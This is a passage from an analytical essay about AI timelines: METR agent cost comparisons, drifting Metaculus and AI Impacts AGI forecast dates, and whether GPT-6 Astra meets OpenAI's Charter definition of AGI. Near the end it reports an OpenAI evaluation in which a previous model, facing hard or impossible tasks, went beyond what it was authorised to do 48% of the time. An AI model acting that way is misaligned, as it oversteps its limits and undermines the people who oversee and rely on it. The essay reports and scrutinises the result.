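METR also compared the cost of agents and people in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast record. The best two cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% cut. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only for budgets up to a limit of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

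Agents therefore have the same kind of gap that driverless cars had, but it has slowed their adoption less because programmers can check an agent's work before running it. Companies can earn money from agents that still need supervision and use it to improve them.

### How the forecast dates for AGI have moved

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. In August 2025 the median answer was April 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The date moved 16 months in 11 months:

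$$s = \frac{16}{11} \approx 1.5$$

The expected wait grew from 20 months to 25, so by this measure AGI receded in a year when AI beat many forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explains that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making forecasts for the year, the researcher already thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

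The wording of the Metaculus question may explain the contrast. A single system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. No company has much reason to put one model through all four tests. The forecast date can move later because nobody has run them, even while AI improves at the skills they measure.

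Metaculus also has a question about the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests and assemble a model car from its instructions. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032, little changed over the year. The dates for the two questions are four years apart, even though many of the same people probably forecast on both. The model car requirement may explain part of the gap, since household robots have developed slowly.

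AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in a later one. But when the 2023 survey asked the same question about every *occupation*, the median answer was 2116. An occupation is only a collection of tasks, yet this small change in wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than the five-year shift between surveys.

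| Forecast | Who answers | What has to exist | How the date moved | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Anyone who signs up | One system that passes four set tests | April 2027 to August 2028, in 11 months | About 1.5 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Anyone who signs up | Harder tests, including building a model car | Little change | Near 0 |
| AI Impacts survey | Published AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 to 2042 | Negative |
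| AI Futures Project | A small team of forecasters | AI that automates coding and then research | Earlier during 2026 | Negative |

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons, so they tend to move earlier when METR reports faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also relies on METR's data, and interprets the January update as suggesting a median of three years to AGI. These forecasts are therefore not independent evidence. If METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities, every forecast extrapolated from them will be too early.

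All these values are also a little old. Metaculus's July figures predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's November reports. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The slip rate of 1.5 could easily have reversed since the summer.

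A much longer series gives a rate close to 1. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of machines able to do any human work by 1985 used roughly the AI Impacts standard. Between that forecast and the 2023 survey, the rate is

$$s = \frac{2047 - 1985}{2023 - 1965} = \frac{62}{58} \approx 1.07$$

The newer median of 2042 brings the rate slightly below 1. Machine translation had almost the same rate and still arrived. So the long record is good reason to distrust any particular date for AGI, but it can't show that the current dates are wrong.

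### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions.

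The ARC Prize Foundation said the result did not prove AGI, because the foundation's games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the objection that the near-perfect score depended on special software that rival developers cannot use.

Critics can doubt that Astra is AGI without raising OpenAI's own standard, so their doubts need not be another case of the AI effect. OpenAI's Charter of 2018, written years before Astra, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating a whole workflow. Two months after the launch, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at more than half of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

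Epoch AI has run a test close to the Charter's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models, including a successor to Astra, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer and a narrow sample of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should have done better.

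Uneven ability doesn't settle whether a model is AGI. Jaeho Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra is ahead of every rival on Epoch's overall index but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software. The Charter's definition covers "most" work, so an AGI could be second-best at programming or even bad at it.

The Charter also requires autonomy, which depends on whether people can leave the system unsupervised. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it was authorised to do. Without production safeguards, the previous model did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI says Astra never did. This result is self-reported, and a perfect score means little without the number of trials. As with crash-free miles, no failures in 100 independent trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. OpenAI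 later abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

So Astra doesn't meet OpenAI's own definition of general AI. The charge of moving the goalposts is fairer against anyone who said before September that learning unfamiliar games would show general intelligence and now says it doesn't. They could defend themselves as Hofstadter did over chess, by explaining what the test turned out to miss. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work are reasonable candidates, and both have the advantage that a future model could pass them.
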